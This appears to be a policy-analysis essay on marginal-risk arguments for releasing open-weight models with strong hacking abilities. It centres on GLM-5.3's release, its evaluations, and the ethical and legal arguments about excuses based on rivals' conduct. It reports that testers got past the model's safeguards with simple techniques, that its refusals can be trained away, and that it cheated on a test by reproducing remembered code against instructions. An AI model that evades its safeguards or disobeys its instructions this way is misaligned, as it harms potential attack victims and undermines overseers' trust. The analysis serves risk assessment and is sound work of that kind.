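Setting precautions by comparing a new open model with the best closed models directs the most effort to the releases most likely to add something new, which is sensible for a single decision. But the best closed models keep improving too. Suppose the danger level is a score of 70, and the best closed model scores 60 when the best open model scores 40. A few years later, they score 90 and 70. The open model has reached the danger level, but it could still qualify for the lightest precautions because it is still 20 points behind. The comparison may also treat an ability as already available because closed models have it, even when their safeguards keep most misusers from using it.

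The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has other provisions that could catch such a model. It recommends suspending any release that crosses fixed "red lines" for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. It also calls for lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot control an open model after release. These provisions have to take priority over the three levels of precaution, or a model could go without the tests that would show it had crossed a red line.

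The framework acknowledges that small increases can compound, and it asks developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold. It doesn't specify how often to review the trend or how large a cumulative increase should concern them. A developer could meet the request by comparing its new model with the best open model of two or three years earlier, and publishing the result alongside the comparison with current rivals.

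## GLM-5.3 and a baseline that became dangerous

In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's own o3 could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. A year later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can carry out some attacks of this kind by itself. A developer that measures a new open model against what people can already download now has to include GLM-5.3 in the baseline, and with it an ability that the leading American companies reserve for vetted users.

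### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of software flaws, from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws before criminals had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

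OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

AISI found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks and matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks against simulated networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

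Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks, around the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the 320-billion-parameter model came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter it with almost no conditions. The release came slightly less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

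GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It also wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company intended some of this improvement.

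The shared base model makes the baseline hard to measure. GLM-5.2 was already public in June, so an organisation with enough skill and computing power could in principle have trained it to a level similar to GLM-5.3's. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed that potential. OpenAI tried to measure this kind of potential in gpt-oss with malicious fine-tuning, but its cyber training barely raised the scores. Z.ai's post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai may have spent far more than OpenAI's assumed attacker could afford, but the contrast suggests that a worst-case estimate depends heavily on how much training the developer tries.

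### How Z.ai justified the release

The reasons Z.ai gave in August concerned safeguards and defence. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense" (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for vulnerabilities.

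None of these is a marginal risk argument. Z.ai did compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the comparison served to show how capable the model was, not that attackers could already get the same help. The reporters Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
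| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

A marginal risk argument would have been weak in any case. Almost nobody who would misuse Mythos 5 could get access to it. Anybody could download GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at exploitation. Kimi K3 may have narrowed that gap somewhat. Z.ai could still have argued from timing, on the grounds that somebody else would soon publish an equally capable model.

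The plan for verified users could work only on Z.ai's own service, because Z.ai can't check who runs a downloaded copy. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

Nevertheless, a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, the two-week delay in releasing the weights was the first that a Chinese developer had publicly justified on safety grounds. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place in the framework that Concordia and Z.ai published in November, which sets precautions by comparison with the best closed models. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5, but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

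### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government-backed technology agency, followed on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai is therefore not the only source for the size of the improvement.

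The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai released them and gave the model 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

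GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios (23%) at least once. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 54%. Completing a scenario at least once is also weak evidence of reliability. An attacker who must avoid detection probably needs reliability, though one who can try many targets may not. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

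In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw. This is a reason to discount high scores on tests that use open-source software. It is a weaker reason to discount the gap between open and closed models, because Irregular had seen closed models do the same. It doesn't affect the three completed network attacks, which came from a different test.

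Irregular also told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. Such failures to follow instructions add a risk of accidents even when the user means no harm.

In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and combine them into a working attack on the Firefox browser. The attack could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website. This is better evidence of practical danger than a benchmark score, because the software was in ordinary use. But it was one success by skilled researchers, and a criminal would still have to get people to visit the website. Lambert (2026), who described the experiment in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also noted that finding an exploit is only one of several steps.

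Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. They found that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. In simulated attacks, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute independently support the finding on capability. Irregular also saw no refusals in 13 scenarios, which supports the finding on safeguards. The exact refusal rate matters less than it would for a closed model, because people can train an open model to stop refusing. Weak safeguards mainly save unskilled attackers the trouble of looking for an altered copy.

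Fasano and colleagues concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They added that defenders could also benefit from the model.

### What a delay is worth

Models like Mythos Preview were going to spread eventually, as Anthropic expected in April. Withholding one could therefore delay public access to their abilities but not prevent it. If an equally capable open model will appear in a few months anyway, the marginal risk of releasing one today is mostly the harm people do with it in those months.

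Suppose, in an invented example, that criminals with a new open-weight model would do $100 million of extra damage a month. Another developer will publish an equally good model in six months, whatever the first one decides. If defenders fix nothing in the meantime, then:

*marginal risk = monthly harm × months of lead = $100 million × 6 = $600 million*

After the sixth month, criminals have the same ability in both worlds, so the difference stops growing.

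Defenders usually do fix things, however. If they remove a share *f* of the remaining danger each month in both worlds, and the lead is *m* months, the formula becomes:

*marginal risk = monthly harm at the start × (1 − (1 − f)^m) ÷ f*

With *f* at 10% and a six-month lead, the result is about $470 million. The table compares total harm over two years, in millions of dollars rounded to the nearest ten, under four assumptions about defenders.

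| What defenders do | Release today | Release in six months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Fix 10% of the remaining danger each month from today | 920 | 450 | 470 |
| Fix 20% a month while only they have the model, then 10% | 920 | 220 | 700 |
| Fix nothing until the model is public, then 10% a month | 920 | 850 | 70 |

A head start helps most when defenders have the model and attackers don't. The delay then prevents more harm than the simple multiplication suggests, because criminals have much less left to attack by the time they get such a model. If everyone ignores the warnings until the model is public, a six-month delay achieves very little.

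Project Glasswing was an attempt to achieve the outcome in the 20% row. It is unclear how close it came, because the 10,000 vulnerabilities are flaws that defenders found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months, because models like Mythos shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited.

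Z.ai's delay was much shorter. In the example, a two-week lead is worth about $50 million, and defenders who fix 10% of the danger a month would remove only about 5% of it in that time. The delay may have been long enough to test the model with partners, but it was hardly long enough for the world to prepare.

The lead is also hard to predict. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared within about three months, which suggests that an open-weight developer's lead over the others is short. If the next equally capable open model had been three months behind GLM-5.3, the marginal risk in the example would be about $270 million with defenders fixing 10% a month. Publishing the weights may also shorten the lead, because rivals can learn from them.

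Delaying release can also hurt some defenders, because only those a company selects can use a withheld model, and they may not include small businesses or volunteers who maintain open-source software. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 could give companies a cheaper way to scan their own systems. A full estimate of the harm from earlier release would subtract the harm from attacks that wider access helps defenders prevent. If public release made enough defenders work faster, it could even prevent more harm than it caused.

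A commentary in Lawfare argued that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everybody to have a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer. That is probably right in the long term, and better security is worthwhile either way. But delaying bad actors' access by five months can still be worth the effort if defenders use the time to install fixes.

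### Later models of the same ability

Once GLM-5.3 is public, a developer with an equally capable open model has no lead to give up by releasing it. The argument for release is most straightforward in this case because attackers can already download GLM-5.3, and it is a good argument when the new model is a near-copy.

The marginal risk argument is weaker when a new model only matches the public model's score. In cybersecurity, defenders can run the public model on their own software and fix what it finds, so that model becomes less useful to attackers over time. Suppose GLM-5.3 can find 100 serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders fix 80 of them. A new model also finds 100 flaws, but GLM-5.3 misses 40 of these. Attackers can then use 60 unfixed flaws, the 20 that remained plus the 40 new ones, even though both models would score the same on any test that counts flaws. A developer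 could check for this by running both models on the same software before release and report any new flaws to the people who maintain it.

Ease of use matters too. GLM-5.3's weights alone take up about 160 gigabytes, even when compressed to four bits per parameter. A later, equally skilled model that ran on an ordinary laptop would reach many more people. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents helping criminals with many tasks could change it greatly. On that view, a cheaper or more convenient model could do more harm than one that scores a few points higher on an exploitation test.

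The comparison helps developers of closed models less, because their best models still outperform GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 completed 72% more attack-development tasks than GLM-5.3 in two hours and 90% more in six. An attacker with time to spare would therefore benefit considerably from Mythos 5 without safeguards, even if they already had GLM-5.3. The marginal risk of removing safeguards is smaller for a closed model that GLM-5.3 can match, though that model may still be easier to use than GLM-5.3.

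Competitor clauses were written for releases like GLM-5.3, but there is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards in response. When Z.ai published the model's weights, both companies still required organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Anthropic became more cautious in November, when it decided to delay new models. This is some evidence that one careless release does not make every other developer drop its protections, at least within the first three months.

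### Was the danger exaggerated?

In early or mid-October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert argued that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, he wrote, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought cyberattacks would have increased, but that this would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new level of risk.

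Lambert had specific warnings in mind. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had predicted chaos, and Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences. Lambert thought they had made a falsifiable prediction that was about to be proved wrong.

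A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, including one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. People began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

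Lambert's case has strengths. The disruption had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and they were finding and fixing flaws. The Wall Street Journal had reported that cyberattack responders were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. He also thought open models helped balance attack and defence, since defenders can use them too.

But little harm in September would not show that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been harmless. Defenders had almost five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If they removed 20% of the remaining danger each month, as in the most favourable row of the table, only about a third of it was left by September. Anthropic would have hoped for little harm after GLM-5.3's release if the restriction worked, and Lambert would expect the same if the danger had been exaggerated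 all along. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws Glasswing found had working fixes on users' machines by then.

People who fear a delayed disaster argue that the start was quiet because criminals need time to learn a new tool, build it into their operations and choose victims, and because companies often notice break-ins long after they happen. Saxe expected attackers to direct teams of AI agents through the stages of a break-in, and groups would have to learn to work this way. This explanation is plausible, but without a time limit, no number of uneventful months would count against it. A forecast that named a kind of incident and a date would be much easier to test.

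### What the October incidents can be blamed on

A disclosure means somebody has reported a flaw, which is often good news. The flaws disclosed in October could have come from defenders using closed models, researchers using GLM-5.3, people working without AI, or investigations of real attacks. The number of disclosures also may not track the harm. Suppose disclosures rise from 100 a month to 300, while faster fixes reduce the share that criminals exploit from 10% to 4%. The number of exploited flaws would rise only from 10 to 12 a month.

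GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had also come out earlier in the summer, and closed models were improving at the same time. A rise in attacks after August could be due to any of these models or to GLM-5.3.

The largest incident of the autumn is a poor example for either side. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, published by The Record in November, reported the FBI's attribution to North Korea. According to a Futurism report that month on Binance's investigation, the thieves had spent months preparing, using tactics that included sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the rest of the theft needed no AI. The preparations may well have begun before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and none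 of these accounts connects the theft to that model.

The lack of a proven link is weak evidence of safety, because misuse of an open model is hard to detect. When somebody misuses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can see the conversations, close the account and publish a report. Z.ai has no such record when somebody runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines. Investigators may recover the attackers' computers or recognise their tools, but they will miss many cases. Published reports of AI misuse will therefore tend to overstate the role of closed models relative to open ones. Defensive work is also hard to see, since a company that uses GLM-5.3 to fix its own software has no reason to announce it.

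Better evidence could come from comparing software that Glasswing's partners searched before August with similar software they did not search. If the unsearched software suffered many more successful attacks once GLM-5.3 was public, the head start probably prevented real harm that releasing a model like Mythos in April would have caused. If both fared about the same, either the restriction achieved little or attackers were not making much use of the new ability. The comparison would have to account for how important the software is, because defenders presumably searched the most important software first, and attackers prefer to target it too.

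## Whether other people's conduct excuses a release

Suppose a developer correctly finds that its new model is nearly identical to an equally dangerous open-weight model that is already public, and that everyone likely to misuse the new model has the old one. The marginal risk of release is then close to zero. Some critics would still object that the developer is defending a dangerous act by pointing to somebody else's recklessness.

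### Two careless laboratories

Krueger, the machine-learning professor whom Zhang quoted on the limits of safety tests, makes this objection by comparing AI development with virus research. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their conduct acceptable. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he thinks it doesn't justify putting everybody's life at risk.

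The example is a weaker objection to marginal risk than it first appears. If the accidents are independent, the second laboratory adds nearly all of its absolute risk, as with the two models that might each escape human control. A correct marginal risk estimate would therefore also be grounds for condemning it. The excuse is harder to dismiss when the harm would happen anyway, for instance because a criminal who can't get one open model will download another that is just as good.

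Krueger's other complaint applies even then. He argues that developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that treating marginal risk as a normal excuse works against such an agreement. A company loses less when negotiations fail if it can use a rival's release to excuse its own. Krueger says he is criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard concept, not particular people's reasons for working on AI.

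### The weapons scientist and the bandits

Philosophers were debating this excuse long before AI companies used it. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of Glover's 1975 paper, starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover was troubled that this excuse would also defend hired killers and torturers, since somebody will always take those jobs.

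He separated the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return with guilty consciences, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for that person to notice.

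Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero. Each bandit has still taken a hundred beans, the equivalent of one lunch. The same applies to a series of model releases that each add a danger too small for any test to detect. If the total danger is large, no developer can count its own addition as zero.

The weapons scientist is harder to answer, because if he is right there is no fraction to count. Glover looked for effects the scientist had overlooked:

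- He could have done useful research instead.
- By accepting the job, he makes such work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion.
- By refusing on principle, he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- Years of acting against his own convictions may weaken them.

Some effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people sell a falling currency, confidence drops and more people sell. A developer that releases a dangerous model could start a spiral if its rivals take the release as a sign that such releases are now normal.

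But Glover judged acts by their consequences, and he accepted that the excuse is sometimes valid. He thought the scientist may take the job if the side effects are too weak to matter. He rejected the idea that people should refuse to take part in something harmful whatever the result, because others may suffer if they refuse.

### Harm that several people cause together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He imagined two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, given what the other does. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit considered absurd.

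Parfit then had to define who belongs to the group. He would also have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

This definition can excuse a person whose act kills someone. In another of Parfit's cases, one person has tricked a victim into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person can save a stranger's life, but only by doing something that kills the victim immediately and painlessly. The second person does it, but only because the victim is already dying. The victim would have lived if the poisoner had acted differently, so under this definition the poisoner alone is responsible. Parfit thought the second person did the right thing.

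The two cases suggest asking any developer that cites a rival's model whether it would have held its own model back if the rival had done so. If not, the two developers resemble the gunmen, and together they have made a dangerous ability public. If it would have held back, and its release now does some good, it is closer to the person who saved the stranger. A company can't prove what it would have done, but its record may be some evidence. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

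Suppose two developers each release a model only because they expect the other to release one. Either could have prevented both releases by holding back and convincing the other that it would, so neither can say that its decision made no difference.

Parfit later changed his mind about the gunmen. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) still held that they act wrongly together, but he no longer thought that either acts wrongly individually, if wrongness depends on what the act actually changes. He treated blame separately, as depending on what each man intended and had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other had every reason to think he was killing somebody. One who was certain the other would fire is harder to blame on that ground, and Parfit thought whether he is to blame might depend on his motives and on whether the two had made an agreement beforehand.

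A developer that relies on marginal risk is like the second gunman, because it knows about the rival and says so. Parfit's later view is therefore more favorable to the developer than his earlier one.

### When refusing would prevent nothing

Defenders of release can reply that by withholding its model, a developer gives up whatever good the model would have done and may prevent no harm.

According to Parfit's draft, if refusing has no downside and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse too, each person should refuse, because doing so might make things better. If refusing has a downside, the right choice depends on what the others are likely to do.

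Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. Each release would give the public $20 million in benefits. Criminals would do $100 million of harm if either model were released, and no more than that if both were. The table shows the net effect on the public.

| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer releases** | −$60 million | −$80 million |
| **Developer holds back** | −$80 million | $0 |

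If the rival is certain to release its model, the developer improves the result by $20 million by releasing its own. If the rival holds back, the developer's release makes the result $80 million worse. With a chance *p* that the rival holds back, the expected effect is:

*expected effect of releasing = $20 million − p × $100 million*

The developer should therefore hold back if *p* is above 20%. If the possible harm is $100 billion instead of $100 million, that threshold falls to 0.02%. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are this high. He noted that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

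The reply is strongest when a rival has already published equally capable weights, because nobody can recall them and *p* is zero. It is much weaker when the developer only predicts that a rival will publish soon. The rival may change its plans, perhaps because the developer has publicly held back. Even if the prediction is correct, criminals could use the developer's model to do harm in the months before the rival's release.

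### Whether a careful developer improves the outcome

A developer might also claim that its presence makes things better because less careful companies would otherwise take its place. MacAskill (2014) made a similar argument about careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measuring the difference people make in a job by comparing what they do with what their replacement would have done.

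One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money he earned to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argued that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation has to explain why Schindler acted admirably. He didn't extend the argument to jobs such as contract killing, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger.

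Schindler's case differs from a model release because a factory had only one person in charge, so while Schindler ran his, a more efficient manager could not. A new AI model doesn't take another off the market, so a careful developer reduces harm only if it draws people away from more dangerous products.

In the earlier chatbot example, the careful company's effect on total harm depends on how many of its users would otherwise have used its rival's chatbot. The company has 6 million users and seriously harms 6 of them a year, while the rival harms 10 in every million. If none of the company's users would have used the rival's chatbot, the company adds 6 serious injuries a year. If 600,000 would have, the total stays the same. If all 6 million would have, the company prevents 54.

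These gains depend on the company's safeguards. If it lowers them to the rival's level, it prevents no injuries, even if all its users would otherwise have used the rival's chatbot. A company therefore can't easily combine this reply with a competitor clause, which would let it cite its rivals as a reason to give up the extra safety that justifies its place in the market.

The reply is even weaker for open-weight models, because attackers can keep the old model when a new one appears, and they can remove the new one's refusals.

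A careful developer could also help indirectly, through safety research or by persuading rivals to copy its practices. That depends on the rivals, who may copy its models' capabilities instead. For example, thezvi predicted that Chinese companies would learn from the output of gpt-oss.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

A developer can consistently believe that marginal risk is a bad rule for the industry but gives the right answer in its own case. If both developers in the table release their models, each has done the best it could given the other's choice, yet the public is $60 million worse off than if both had held back. Parfit's draft describes this kind of result as one where each acts rightly but they act wrongly together.

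People usually challenge such reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this question less useful than it sounds because, as the philosopher David Lyons argued, the answer depends on how fully the act is described. It would obviously be bad if every developer released dangerous models, but it would add no misuse if each released one only when an identical model was already public and everyone who might misuse the new model already had the old one. The excuse fails as a general rule once developers accept models that are merely similar and add a little harm, because risk can then gradually increase.

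Glover ended his paper by suggesting, with some irony, that people who accept the excuse should sometimes not say so in print, since others might use it carelessly. AI companies can hardly follow this advice, because their policies are public and outsiders need to see the reasons behind a release. But rivals also learn from the published reasoning what the company will do if they release something dangerous, so it can guide their decisions too. How much harm this does depends on whether they also use the reasoning as an excuse.

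Fairness also matters. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, replies that people may think it unfair when someone doesn't do their part, even if this burdens nobody else. The disagreement doesn't affect most cases of weakened safeguards, because a company that saves money this way can undercut rivals that keep theirs, which does burden them.

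Parfit offered a more cooperative alternative in *Reasons and Persons*. Each person promises to do what is best for the group on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. He thought it hard to get everyone in a large group to agree, but there are few leading AI developers (Krueger counts between three and ten). The main obstacles are that developers might break their promises and that nobody may be able to check. In its policy, Anthropic makes a somewhat similar promise to match its competitors' risk reduction, but only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that it has contained the risk.

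### Legal liability

A similar problem arises in law when several people help cause the same injury. Under a common legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" their conduct. In the earlier example of the five asbestos mines, every owner could escape liability under this test. Williams and colleagues say that some legal systems therefore abandon it when several parties contribute to a harm, which would let a court hold all five owners liable.

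The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, whom Parfit quotes in his draft, also thought the test breaks down in cases like the two gunmen. They wanted to supplement it by asking whether an act would generally have been sufficient to cause the harm. This works well for the gunmen but less well for the mines, because exposure at one mine was not enough by itself.

The asbestos example fits AI best when several models contribute to the same harm, such as when someone uses two of them to make fake sexual images of the same person. It fits less well when a criminal uses only one model and its developer argues that another would have served just as well, because the other model contributed nothing to the harm. That developer is more like a mine owner who says the worker would otherwise have taken a job at another dangerous mine, and the asbestos example doesn't settle how a court should treat that argument.

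Misuse cases also differ from the mine case in that a criminal uses the AI developer's model to harm the victim, whereas the mine owners exposed the worker to asbestos themselves. Accidents are closer to the mine case, because a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its user directly. With open-weight models, a victim of misuse may also struggle to prove which model the criminal used.

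Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, but they consider liability a real risk for AI companies in principle. They think the case could be particularly strong against a company that recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Before OpenAI can use its competitor clause, it must assess the effect on the risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. Both steps are good for transparency, but a victim's lawyers might also use them as evidence that the company knew about the danger.
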